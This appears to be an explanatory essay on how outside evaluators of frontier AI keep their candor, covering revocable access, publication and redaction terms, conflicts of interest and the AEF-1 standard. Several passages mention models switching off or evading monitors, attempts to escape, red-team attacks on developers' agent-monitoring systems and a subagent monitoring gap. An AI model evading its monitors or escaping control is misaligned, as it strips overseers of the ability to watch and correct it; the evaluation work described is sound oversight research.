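METR also left out some unflattering claims that it said were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A reader who commented on the summary took this to mean that METR was preserving its relationships. METR's wording doesn't go that far, and any careful author leaves out weak and irrelevant material. But METR mentioned these omissions while explaining how its relationships had affected its work, and it didn't say whether it had held favorable claims to the same standard. A colleague with no role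 in the project could check this by reviewing everything the team cut, favorable or not.

METR stood by its claims and conclusions despite these pressures. It had little to gain from admitting the pressures, so its admission is more believable than an outsider's suspicion would be. Its view that its conclusions held up is weaker evidence, because people judge their own bias poorly, as the forensic experts did. The note doesn't show how different the report would have been if METR hadn't needed the companies' cooperation.

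### Leaving without notice

METR let each company leave the project silently, for any reason, at any point before the company approved the use of its non-public information. This may have helped persuade four competitors to join a project with no established template, but readers can't know whether another company joined and then left.

Silent departures can make an industry look safer than it is. If five developers join a review and the only one with a serious weakness leaves, the published report will cover the other four and show no serious weaknesses. Even if nobody leaves, evaluators have a reason to avoid upsetting a company that they know can withdraw.

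An evaluator can let developers withdraw but keep withdrawals public by publishing the list of participants on the first day and updating it if one leaves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a similar compromise, in which a developer may block publication of the findings but the public still learns the purpose and dates of the review. If some developers refuse to join on these terms, the evaluator could publish the names of all the developers it invited.

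### Is revocable access worth having?

When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, he compared them to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. Gyges rejected the comparison because bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't opt out of them, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges wrote that METR's staff would know they could be "kicked out" if they displeased Anthropic, and that Anthropic could at least have signed an agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers. Gyges also argued that METR, which told the press it has about 35 employees, is too small to check a company with thousands.

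METR had once made a similar point about its own role. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that it hadn't meant to claim it was providing meaningful oversight, and that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots. Part of the dispute is therefore about what to call the work. An evaluator can produce useful measurements without the power to stop anything, but if the developer compares it to a regulator, the public may wrongly assume it has that power.

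The case for voluntary access is that it has already produced findings that outsiders couldn't have made. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and discovered that a bug had left calls by subagents (helpers that an AI agent starts for part of a task) unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. But telling a developer to delay a major release would strain the relationship much more than reporting a bug that takes a day to fix.

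METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public since Gyges wrote. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The review shows that an evaluator with revocable access can contradict the company it evaluates, at least when the two agree on the overall level of danger. If Anthropic gives METR equally good access to its next models, that will be further evidence against Gyges's view.

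Supporters of voluntary access think it can still be inadequate. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomes the companies' commitments but warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily signed agreements with four assessors, but wrote that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged two months earlier.

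The disagreement depends largely on which side can more easily do without the other. The reader who commented on METR's summary thought that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Developers do need evaluators to some extent. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and dropping METR after a harsh report would look bad. But Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture and is talking to other organizations, so it could drop one evaluator and still keep the pledge.

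### Redwood's position

Some evaluators would lose less if developers cut them off. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote on the forum LessWrong that Redwood isn't very dependent on official relationships with developers, and that losing them would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat." In the example above, if only $300,000 of the evaluator's $3 million depended on access to developers, the same 20-point drop across all of them would reduce its expected income by $60,000 instead of $600,000.

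This is Redwood's assessment of itself, and no one has compared its reports with those of more dependent evaluators. Even so, someone choosing a review team could look for an organization that does most of its work without developers' help. It may need time to learn a particular developer's systems, so it makes sense to pair it with an organization that already knows them.

Even independent evaluators have to decide how to rate a developer that refuses access, which Shlegeris describes as a dilemma. If they make their best guess about what they can't see, a developer that is doing unusually badly gains by hiding it. If they assume the worst, the rating may be wrong and the developer can dismiss it as uninformed. The ratings project AI Lab Watch initially marked Google down on security because the company disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff found the project less credible as a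 result. One solution is to publish two ratings, one for the estimated risk and another for how much the developer let the evaluator see.

### The embedded-evaluation letter

On September 18, 2026, six days after Altman's pledge, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out terms for this kind of work. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It has five conditions:

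- **Independence:** Developers shouldn't own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them or reward them for particular findings.
- **Several viewpoints:** Each developer should host more than one evaluation organization and let them explain where they disagree.
- **Transparency:** Evaluators should be able to describe their methods, findings and access, and speak directly to the company's board.
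- **Protection from retaliation:** A developer shouldn't punish evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions.
- **Access:** Evaluators should see what the developer's own senior risk staff can see, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The protection from retaliation includes continued funding after a critical report and safeguards against lawsuits. The letter doesn't specifically mention the easiest form of retaliation, offering less access next time. Hosting several evaluators could make this even easier, because a developer with four can lose one without much trouble. A contract should therefore bar the developer from reducing access because of an evaluator's conclusions.

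The people who wrote and signed the letter have an interest in it. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists METR among the Forum's members, and several signatories lead organizations that could do the evaluations. Bak-Coleman first criticized the Forum in response to the letter, questioning whether the Forum's members met the demand that evaluators be "meaningfully independent." The conditions may still be sound, but a developer that promises to follow them shouldn't have to use only evaluators from the Forum. The letter also asks developers to give other independent researchers broader access.

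### Terms that a critical report can't change

The simplest protection is access for a fixed term. Before work starts, the contract should list the models, systems and staff the evaluator can access, and for how long. Two years is long enough to cover several releases. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends agreeing in advance on access rights and on a way to request more if something unexpected turns up. A developer that refuses a request should explain why.

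As with a multi-year fee, pressure returns as the term runs out. The developer could avoid this by deciding each year, before it sees that year's findings, whether to extend access by another year. The evaluator would then always have at least a year of access left when it delivered a critical report. This also avoids a problem with one-off reviews, which developers may commission mainly when they expect good news.

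Long stays create a different risk, because evaluators may grow close to the people they work beside. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests having colleagues who don't work at the developer review the findings from time to time. Rotating staff would also help if the organization has enough people.

The developer will sometimes need to end access, for example if an evaluator leaks secrets or ignores security rules. The contract should list these grounds and say that an evaluator's methods, questions and conclusions are never among them. If one person breaks the rules, the developer should suspend that person and let their organization send a replacement. An outside arbitrator should see the evidence within a week or two. Without an arbitrator, a developer could use a minor security lapse as an excuse to end access, and outsiders would have to guess at the real reason, as they did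 after the OpenAI dismissals.

Finally, the evaluator should be able to announce without permission that its access has ended or shrunk. One sentence is enough, such as "On March 3 the developer reduced our access from 20 days to 5." The developer can add its reasons. Public notice discourages retaliation, but it works poorly against small reductions that no one has measured.

### Measuring access

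A common scale makes such reductions easier to see. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access, which they think match the code's three standards.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be suitable | Standard in the code |
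|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's answers to prompts, with minimal information about the model | A minor update or a low-risk model | Best practice |
| AL2 | A limited view of the model's internal workings, with substantial information | A significant jump in ability | State of the art |
| AL3 | Full access to the internal workings, including the ability to retrain the model, with comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results | More innovative processes |

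Deeper access can reveal dangers that ordinary testing misses. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluations, especially those that look for deception, must advance as models do. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels as part of their case for deep, secure access to non-public information.

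A single level can hide important differences. In the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, METR could only send prompts and read the model's reasoning and answers, which fits AL1, but it received far more than minimal information. An evaluator should report model access, information and time separately. Then, if a developer allows 20 days before a critical report and five days after it, readers can notice and ask for an explanation.

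### Testing without permission

Once a model is on sale, an evaluator can test it through an ordinary account, which leaves the developer with less power over the evaluator. The developer can still close the account, but it can't take back a model that anyone can download.

Testing after release has serious limitations. The public version has its safeguards switched on, and usage limits may keep evaluators from repeating a test enough times to get a reliable result. The test also comes too late to stop the release. But evaluators can still do it if they lose access before release, and it lets others check some of what an evaluator more dependent on the developer reported before release. Charnock and colleagues also want developers to keep older models available so that outsiders can repeat earlier tests.

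Evaluators who test without permission may break a developer's terms of use. A safe harbor is a promise not to take legal action against people who do such work in good faith and within agreed limits. Companies often make similar promises to security researchers who report software flaws. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed adding a technical safe harbor, which would also protect AI researchers from account suspension.

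A safe harbor has to define its limits clearly. A developer could reasonably exclude stealing user data or publishing instructions for a weapon, but a vague ban on "harmful use" would leave evaluators unsure which tests are allowed. Even a well-written safe harbor doesn't require the developer to share its next model early, so it helps people who test public models more than embedded evaluators.

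### Access required by law

Governments can give evaluators access that doesn't require the company's permission. American nuclear plants each have at least two resident government inspectors, and bank supervisors keep a continuous presence at the largest banks. The companies can't remove them after a bad report.

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, a similar power over general-purpose AI models. Under Article 92 the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

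The Act mentions source code and other technical means of access without listing them all. A draft regulation from March 2026 is more specific. As Uuk (2026) explains in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, it covers the model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), the computers that run it and every level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission could also make a developer turn off logging that would reveal the evaluation as it happens. A developer that can watch the tests could adjust the model before they are finished.

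Uuk, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, supported these powers but found gaps in the draft. It set no minimum length for an evaluation and didn't require the Commission to publish the results. It also didn't protect the identity of businesses that complain about a developer. These businesses may depend on the developer's model to run their own products, and they could lose access for complaining, just as an evaluator could.

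The experts may have the same problem. The draft considers their contracts with developers over the previous 12 months, but Uuk points out that this misses other ties, including arrangements for computing access. A developer couldn't end an expert's work for the Commission, but it could refuse that expert's organization early access to its next model. The Commission could ask experts to declare any access they receive or are seeking, and choose at least some who don't need that access for their other work.

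## Agreeing who controls publication and redaction

Guaranteed access does little for the public if the developer can stop an evaluator from reporting what it found. Most contracts give the developer some say over the report, which may be a veto over publication or a redaction right, meaning a right to remove specified information before the report appears. Developers often have good reasons for wanting these rights. An evaluator should agree on the limits of these rights before work starts, while it can still turn the job down.

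### Five degrees of control

Suppose an evaluator drafts this sentence: "The model switched off its monitor in 12 of 200 test runs by exploiting a flaw in the logging software." The table shows what could happen to that sentence under each kind of control, from strongest to weakest.

| Developer's right | What can happen to the sentence | Interest the right can serve |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Nobody outside ever reads it | Protecting a secret that runs through the whole report |
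| Approval of the whole text | The developer withholds approval until it reads "The model sometimes interfered with monitoring" | Preventing mistakes by an evaluator that doesn't know the system |
| Open-ended redaction | "The model [removed] in [removed] test runs" | Protecting trade secrets that nobody foresaw |
| Redaction within listed categories | "The model switched off its monitor in 12 of 200 test runs by exploiting [security detail removed]" | Protecting customer data, legal advice, unfixed security flaws and named technical secrets |
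| Comment only | It appears in full, next to the developer's reply | Correcting factual errors |

A right to approve the whole text is close to a veto, because the developer can keep refusing until the evaluator gives up. It can also mislead readers more than a veto, because someone may ask what happened to a report that never appears, but readers can't tell that a published sentence used to be stronger.

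A developer with open-ended redaction rights can slant a report without changing a word of what remains. Suppose an evaluator has ten pieces of non-public evidence, five reassuring and five worrying, and the developer removes four of the worrying ones. Readers then see five reasons for confidence and one for concern. Oostrom found a similar problem in drug research, where trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well.

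A list of categories limits this as long as each category names a kind of information, such as customers' names, so that any reader can check whether a passage contains it. A category like information that "could harm the company's competitive position" is a matter of opinion and would usually cover bad findings. Even a clear category needs a definition. A company can copy a lawyer into an ordinary safety discussion and later call the messages legal advice, so the contract could protect only messages whose main purpose was to ask for or give such advice.

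Developers do have secrets worth protecting. Anthropic points out that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Evaluators accept much of this secrecy. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they discuss it by codename. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes no sensitive information got out.

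But control over a report protects only the information that would have appeared in it. It doesn't prevent theft or stop an evaluator from privately telling a competitor what they learned.

### The negotiations behind the promises

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on October 13 that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters relied mainly on two anonymous sources familiar with the talks.

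According to Reuters, the companies feared that embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures address leaks directly, which weakens the case for letting companies control the published text to prevent them. But an employee may tell an evaluator less when a colleague is watching, and a ban covering whole organizations would have prevented METR from assessing four developers at once, as it did in the spring.

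Another person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. This problem is harder to solve than leaks because the evaluator can't remove the overlap by being careful.

Stan (2026) writes in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, and that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved beyond that position.

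Anthropic told Reuters that this description didn't fit all its work. It said established partners choose their own methods, draw their own conclusions and decide what to publish. With a new firm, Anthropic reserves the right to review and approve reports until the firm understands its models.

This argument has some merit. A firm that has never tested such a model could mistake a broken tool for a weak model and publish false reassurance. But Anthropic could correct that mistake by commenting on the draft, or an experienced evaluator could check the draft. Approval also gives the developer the most control over new firms, which most need to please it because they have no reputation to fall back on and want a second contract. A firm that accepts this term should insist that it end after the first report, and should disclose the developer's approval in that report.

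OpenAI told Reuters it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can disclose that it made large cuts. This seems to conflict with the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, which require written approval before an assessor publishes anything, though the excerpts may apply to other kinds of work. Either way, an evaluator should go by its own contract.

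### Anthropic's terms with METR

On October 15, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work with access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal communications and information about the architecture of its models. The terms also allow METR to describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

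These terms apparently covered none of the three reports about Anthropic that METR published over the next three weeks. On October 20 METR published its review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings in Anthropic's August risk report, the company's own written case about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic apparently had a veto over that review, but it removed nothing.

The other two reports, which came out on November 5, were METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and its review of the risk report's coverage of the same subject. For both, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider right than the one it had announced in October. METR had started the work on August 12, two months before the announcement, which probably explains the difference.

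Anthropic used this right heavily in the assessment. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. The company said it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

That explanation is plausible for this report. METR was studying what makes Anthropic's research faster, and a competitor could use the same evidence to speed up its own. If faster development is the danger, publishing the evidence might add to it. But the explanation is based on an effect of publication that almost any fact about a successful research program could have. Under categories like those announced in October, Anthropic would have to show that a passage concerned, for example, a model's architecture. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence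 would have fallen within such categories.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have used its right to remove non-public information just to avoid embarrassment. According to Brinsa, the private version of the risk report expressed less confidence than the public one that the speedup was still below a factor of two. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. Anthropic could have removed that figure as non-public information, but it let METR publish it.

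### OpenAI's terms with its four assessors

OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors on November 16. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include dispute resolution and responsible disclosure periods. In software security, a responsible disclosure period gives a company time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it.

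Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable." Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

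The rule about unfavorable findings will be hard to enforce, because when a finding is both unfavorable and confidential, OpenAI could cite only its confidentiality.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor stopped working for a week. If Apollo can't see the logs and OpenAI won't confirm the account, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from unverified claims, which may be wrong, but it also gives the company control over problems that outsiders would learn about only from its staff. NPR reported that when an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI will therefore often know who the source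 was, and some employees may keep quiet after the dismissals in October.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week study of OpenAI's own alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. This right is open-ended, though Transluce can disclose whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce will also report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined.

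The agreement goes further for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one, but it can't publish any results about them. The ban keeps unannounced products secret, but it also keeps the public from learning about models that staff may already be using with wider permissions than any customer gets. Transluce and OpenAI plan to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, when they could agree to lift the ban on each model once OpenAI releases it.

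Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above OpenAI's managers will read whatever they redact. Transluce can also take a dispute over redactions to the committee if OpenAI's staff and executives don't resolve it. Transluce calls the committee independent, but it belongs to the foundation's board, so it isn't a neutral judge between the two sides. The announced terms set no deadline for OpenAI's redaction requests or the committee's answer.

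METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. It has already published unwelcome findings about OpenAI. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

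Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If so, control over publication matters less, as long as OpenAI doesn't cite Goodfire's work as outside evidence that its models are safe.

### Telling readers that something is missing

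An evaluator that has to leave something out can still tell readers about the gap. A statement on redactions covers whether the developer removed anything, whether it mattered to the conclusions and whether the removal was justified. Here is an invented example:

"The developer removed six passages. Two describe a security flaw the developer has not fixed yet, and we agree they should stay private. The other four concern how often the model evaded monitoring. Our main conclusion depends on these four, and we do not think they fall into any category that our contract allows the developer to remove."

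METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 was an easy case because, according to Lucas Sato of METR, none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. The redactions, which Sato listed on LessWrong, were details of an "assurance checklist," some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI.

An evaluator has to see the text both with and without the redactions to judge whether they are justified. Anthropic gave METR both versions of its 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR (2025) concluded that, on balance, Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions. METR (2026) assessed the redactions in a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 against four criteria, including their scope. In both cases Anthropic was redacting its own report. An evaluator may find it harder to be fair about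 cuts to its own work, so a colleague who didn't write the report could judge them instead.

These statements don't cover evidence that a developer leaves out of its own report from the start, so a reader could wrongly assume that a report without visible redactions discloses everything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of Anthropic's report with five passages that the public version lacks, and on answers to more than two dozen questions. METR didn't review whether it was appropriate for Anthropic to leave out non-public evidence.

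Some agreements let the evaluator publish non-public evidence only after the developer approves it. For the spring report on four developers, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public one. The companies had no editorial control, though METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information after they commented. Under this kind of agreement, a developer can keep evidence secret by not replying. The evaluator should therefore list the evidence it asked to publish but couldn't.

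### When readers have to trust the evaluator's judgment

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed came with a detailed statement, including a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. METR still found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted information.

Readers could check part of the reasoning. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR settled on about 2 but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. An outside statistician can dispute METR's choice of figure but can't tell how much the missing evidence should have raised or lowered it.

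METR wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both uncertain about it. If Anthropic had removed a log that plainly recorded a model escaping, readers would only have had to trust METR to report the log honestly. Because the evidence was ambiguous, they also have to trust METR's interpretation, and one of the evaluators was in job talks with Anthropic.

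Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack, had drawn the same distinction six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie. But she thinks they shouldn't have to trust an evaluator's judgment on difficult scientific questions, and should be able to read the evidence and form their own view. Publishing the evidence also makes it easier to spot evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly with the company. Cotra concedes that no report can be perfectly transparent. The Hugging Face report left out the team's prompts and code, although she believed a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could.

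Cotra also wants competitors to read these reports. She argues that AI companies need to learn how others manage risks in enough detail to copy their methods, and that they learn mainly from public documents because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. Anthropic, however, removed evidence so that competitors wouldn't benefit from it. A contract can partly reconcile the two aims by allowing publication of evidence about safeguards and protecting evidence about making models more capable. This would work well for a study of monitoring but would hardly help with a study of research speed, in which nearly all the evidence is about capability.

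An evaluator can at least show readers how much they are taking on trust by publishing one conclusion based only on the public evidence and another based on everything it saw. For example, it might write that the public evidence supports any speedup from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the full evidence points to about two. It could also report how many worrying and how many reassuring items were removed. In the earlier example, readers would learn that the developer had removed four of the five worrying items and none of the reassuring ones, so they would know the report was slanted without seeing any confidential details.

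Better still, a second evaluator could examine the unredacted evidence and reach its own conclusion before seeing the first one's. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, stressed expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. A redaction does less damage if others can repeat the test on the released model.

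### Terms to ask for

The agreements of autumn 2026 are too new to show which terms make reports more candid, so the following proposals rest on reasoning more than evidence. The contract should let the evaluator publish everything except specific passages that belong to a listed category. It also needs a timetable, such as this one:

| Working day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator sends the developer the full draft |
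| 10 | The developer's deadline for comments and redaction requests, each with a category and a short reason |
| 15 | The evaluator publishes everything not in dispute, with a statement on redactions |
| 25 | A neutral arbiter decides the disputed passages, and the evaluator publishes those the arbiter allows |

A university researcher can usually allow a sponsor 30 days to comment, but a test of a new model may be out of date by then. The developer shouldn't be able to restart the comment period by asking for a new draft. The 90-day limit in a red-teamer's contract can also apply here to unfixed security flaws, with the arbiter deciding on any extension.

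The contract should also settle what happens if the developer doesn't reply. A clause could read, "If the developer has not identified a passage and its category by the tenth working day, the evaluator may publish the draft as it stands." The evaluator would still have to remove customers' personal data and instructions for attackers, because those are unsafe to publish whether or not the developer replies.

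Both sides should choose the arbiter before work begins, when neither knows what the findings will be. The arbiter could be a retired judge with a technical adviser, neither of whom does business with the developer. The two sides can deposit the arbiter's fee in advance, so that the arbiter earns the same whatever the decision. If the arbiter rejects a redaction request, the developer should reimburse the evaluator for its share of the fee. Otherwise a rich developer could ask to redact every page until a small nonprofit evaluator ran out of money.

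The evaluator should be free to give the unredacted report to a regulator. The regulator can then act on evidence that the public can't see, and the developer gains less by removing a bad finding. In the European Union, the AI Office would be a natural recipient. Developers may worry that someone will get the report through a freedom-of-information request, so it makes sense to check beforehand how the regulator protects trade secrets. If no regulator will take the report, the evaluator can give it to a board committee, as Transluce will. An outside archive could keep another copy and release it after two years, when many of the secrets will have lost their value.

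A small evaluator may not have the bargaining power to get all of this. It should still refuse any contract that forbids it from disclosing that the developer removed material and whether the evaluator's conclusions depended on that material. Under such a contract, an evaluator could report honestly to the developer and still have its name on a misleading public report.

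## Checking a finished review for lost candor

Readers of a published review can often judge how far to trust it from the report, its appendices and the developer's own documents, even though they have no say over the reviewer's contract and usually never meet the reviewer.

### Find the payer, the chooser and the editor

A reader should first find out who paid for the review, who chose the reviewer and who could change or block the text. METR discloses some of this at the top of its reports. For example, its summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, published on November 9, includes a note on independence (METR, 2026). METR did the work under an unpaid agreement and drafted the summary, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. A reader who knew only that METR was unpaid would probably assume that METR alone decided the wording.

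If a report leaves out who paid for the review, who picked the reviewer or who approved the text, the reader can ask the reviewer. Until someone answers, it is safest to assume it was the developer.

### Compare the question with the claim

It helps to write down the developer's claim and the reviewer's question, one sentence each, and compare them. Suppose a developer cites an outside test as evidence that its assistant is safe for teenagers. If the testers only checked whether the assistant refused 500 requests for drug recipes, their work may be excellent, but it doesn't show how the assistant treats a depressed teenager.

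The released model may also differ from the one METR observed. METR's observations about Mythos 5.2 date from September 23, almost seven weeks before it published them, and concern a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". A reader would have to ask Anthropic whether the model changed between that snapshot and the release.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), calls for enough detail about the context of use for readers to judge how broadly the results apply. Evaluators should also explain what they measured, how they measured it and why the method suits the purpose. If a report lacks these details, readers should treat the developer's broader claim as untested.

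### Compare the evidence with the wording

A reviewer might run 60 tests, see no failures and write, "The system does not leak private data." But a system that leaked data 5% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of showing no leaks in 60 tests (0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times). The tests can't rule out a leak rate of nearly 5%, or almost 50,000 leaks in a million uses.

When a reviewer reports no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. A reviewer therefore needs about 3,000 clean tests to support a claim that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, assuming the tests resemble real use.

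The reader should then compare the reviewer's wording with the developer's. If the reviewer wrote "we saw no leaks in 60 tests" and the developer wrote in the system card that "outside experts confirmed that the system protects private data," the reviewer was candid but the developer overstated the finding.

### Look for drafts, dissent and missing passages

An earlier version of a review can show what the developer's comments changed. The reader should also check whether the whole team agreed and whether the reviewer states what the developer removed.

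Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, give a fairly full account of this kind for METR. They state that Anthropic removed nothing, and that after hearing from the company they made minor changes to wording, clarity and methodology but changed none of their conclusions. Readers still have to trust that the changes were minor, though they could check if METR published the draft with the changes marked. Even a marked draft wouldn't show a criticism that a reviewer never wrote down because the developer was sure to object.

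### Look for someone who repeated the work

The most convincing check is for an independent team to repeat a random sample of the tests, as engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. Neither the reviewer nor the developer should choose the sample.

Readers with some technical skill can check a review of a public model by repeating some of its tests. Suppose a review reports that the model failed 5% of the time, and a reader who repeats 50 randomly chosen tests finds six failures. If the true rate were 5%, six or more failures would occur only about 4% of the time. The reviewer may have been lenient, or the developer may have changed the model since the review, so the reader should ask the reviewer about the difference before accusing anyone.

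Although no outsider can repeat a review of confidential evidence, the reader can still find out whether a regulator, a board committee or a second evaluator saw the same material and reached its own conclusion.

### What AEF-1 requires

Evaluators can make conflicts of interest easier to find by completing a standard form. One such form is the checklist in AEF-1, a standard on independence, access and transparency that the AI Evaluator Forum published on December 4, 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, and METR (2025) reported that its own staff contributed to the standard. Both organizations therefore helped write the rules by which readers judge them, and evaluators fill in the checklist about their own work.

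AEF-1 calls the developer the "system provider." Section 2.2 requires that the provider "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The AI Evaluator Forum holds that evaluators shouldn't accept any reward that depends on their findings. Its September letter includes this among its conditions and cites AEF-1 as an example of such terms.

Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation." More specific items follow, including one on shares that the developer's competitors own in the evaluator and one on whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor.

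Under section 2.4 of AEF-1, an evaluator can disclose a conflict and keep it. A report that follows AEF-1 may still come from a team with serious conflicts, so the reader has to check the answers on the form as well as whether it was completed. The Forum's letter lists Transluce, METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio as early adopters.

### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

In December 2026 Bak-Coleman argued that the standard has large loopholes. He described a hypothetical evaluator, Andy, who co-founded an AI company with his sister, gave her his shares and left to start an evaluation organization. Their father invested in the company, and his charity funds Andy's organization. While Andy is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there with new shares and four times his salary. Bak-Coleman wrote that no specific prompt on the checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

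He is right about most of the specific prompts, but the general duty in section 2.4 would cover Andy's job offer and probably everything else. The disagreement is over whether a general duty is enough. An evaluator has to recognize a conflict before disclosing it, and the forensic experts in the payment studies mostly didn't see their own bias. A direct question about job offers leaves less to the evaluator's judgment.

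The objection about recent employment and job offers is the best supported, because the word "simultaneously" excludes past and future jobs. Besides the METR evaluator in job talks with Anthropic, Bak-Coleman cites Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could persuade people and is listed as a contributor on the GPT-4o system card. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o. This doesn't show that Hewitt went easy on the model, but a reader would want to know it. The general duty works to some extent, since METR disclosed its evaluator's job talks. A better question would be, "In the past four years, has anyone on the team worked or consulted for the developer or a competitor, or discussed a job with one?"

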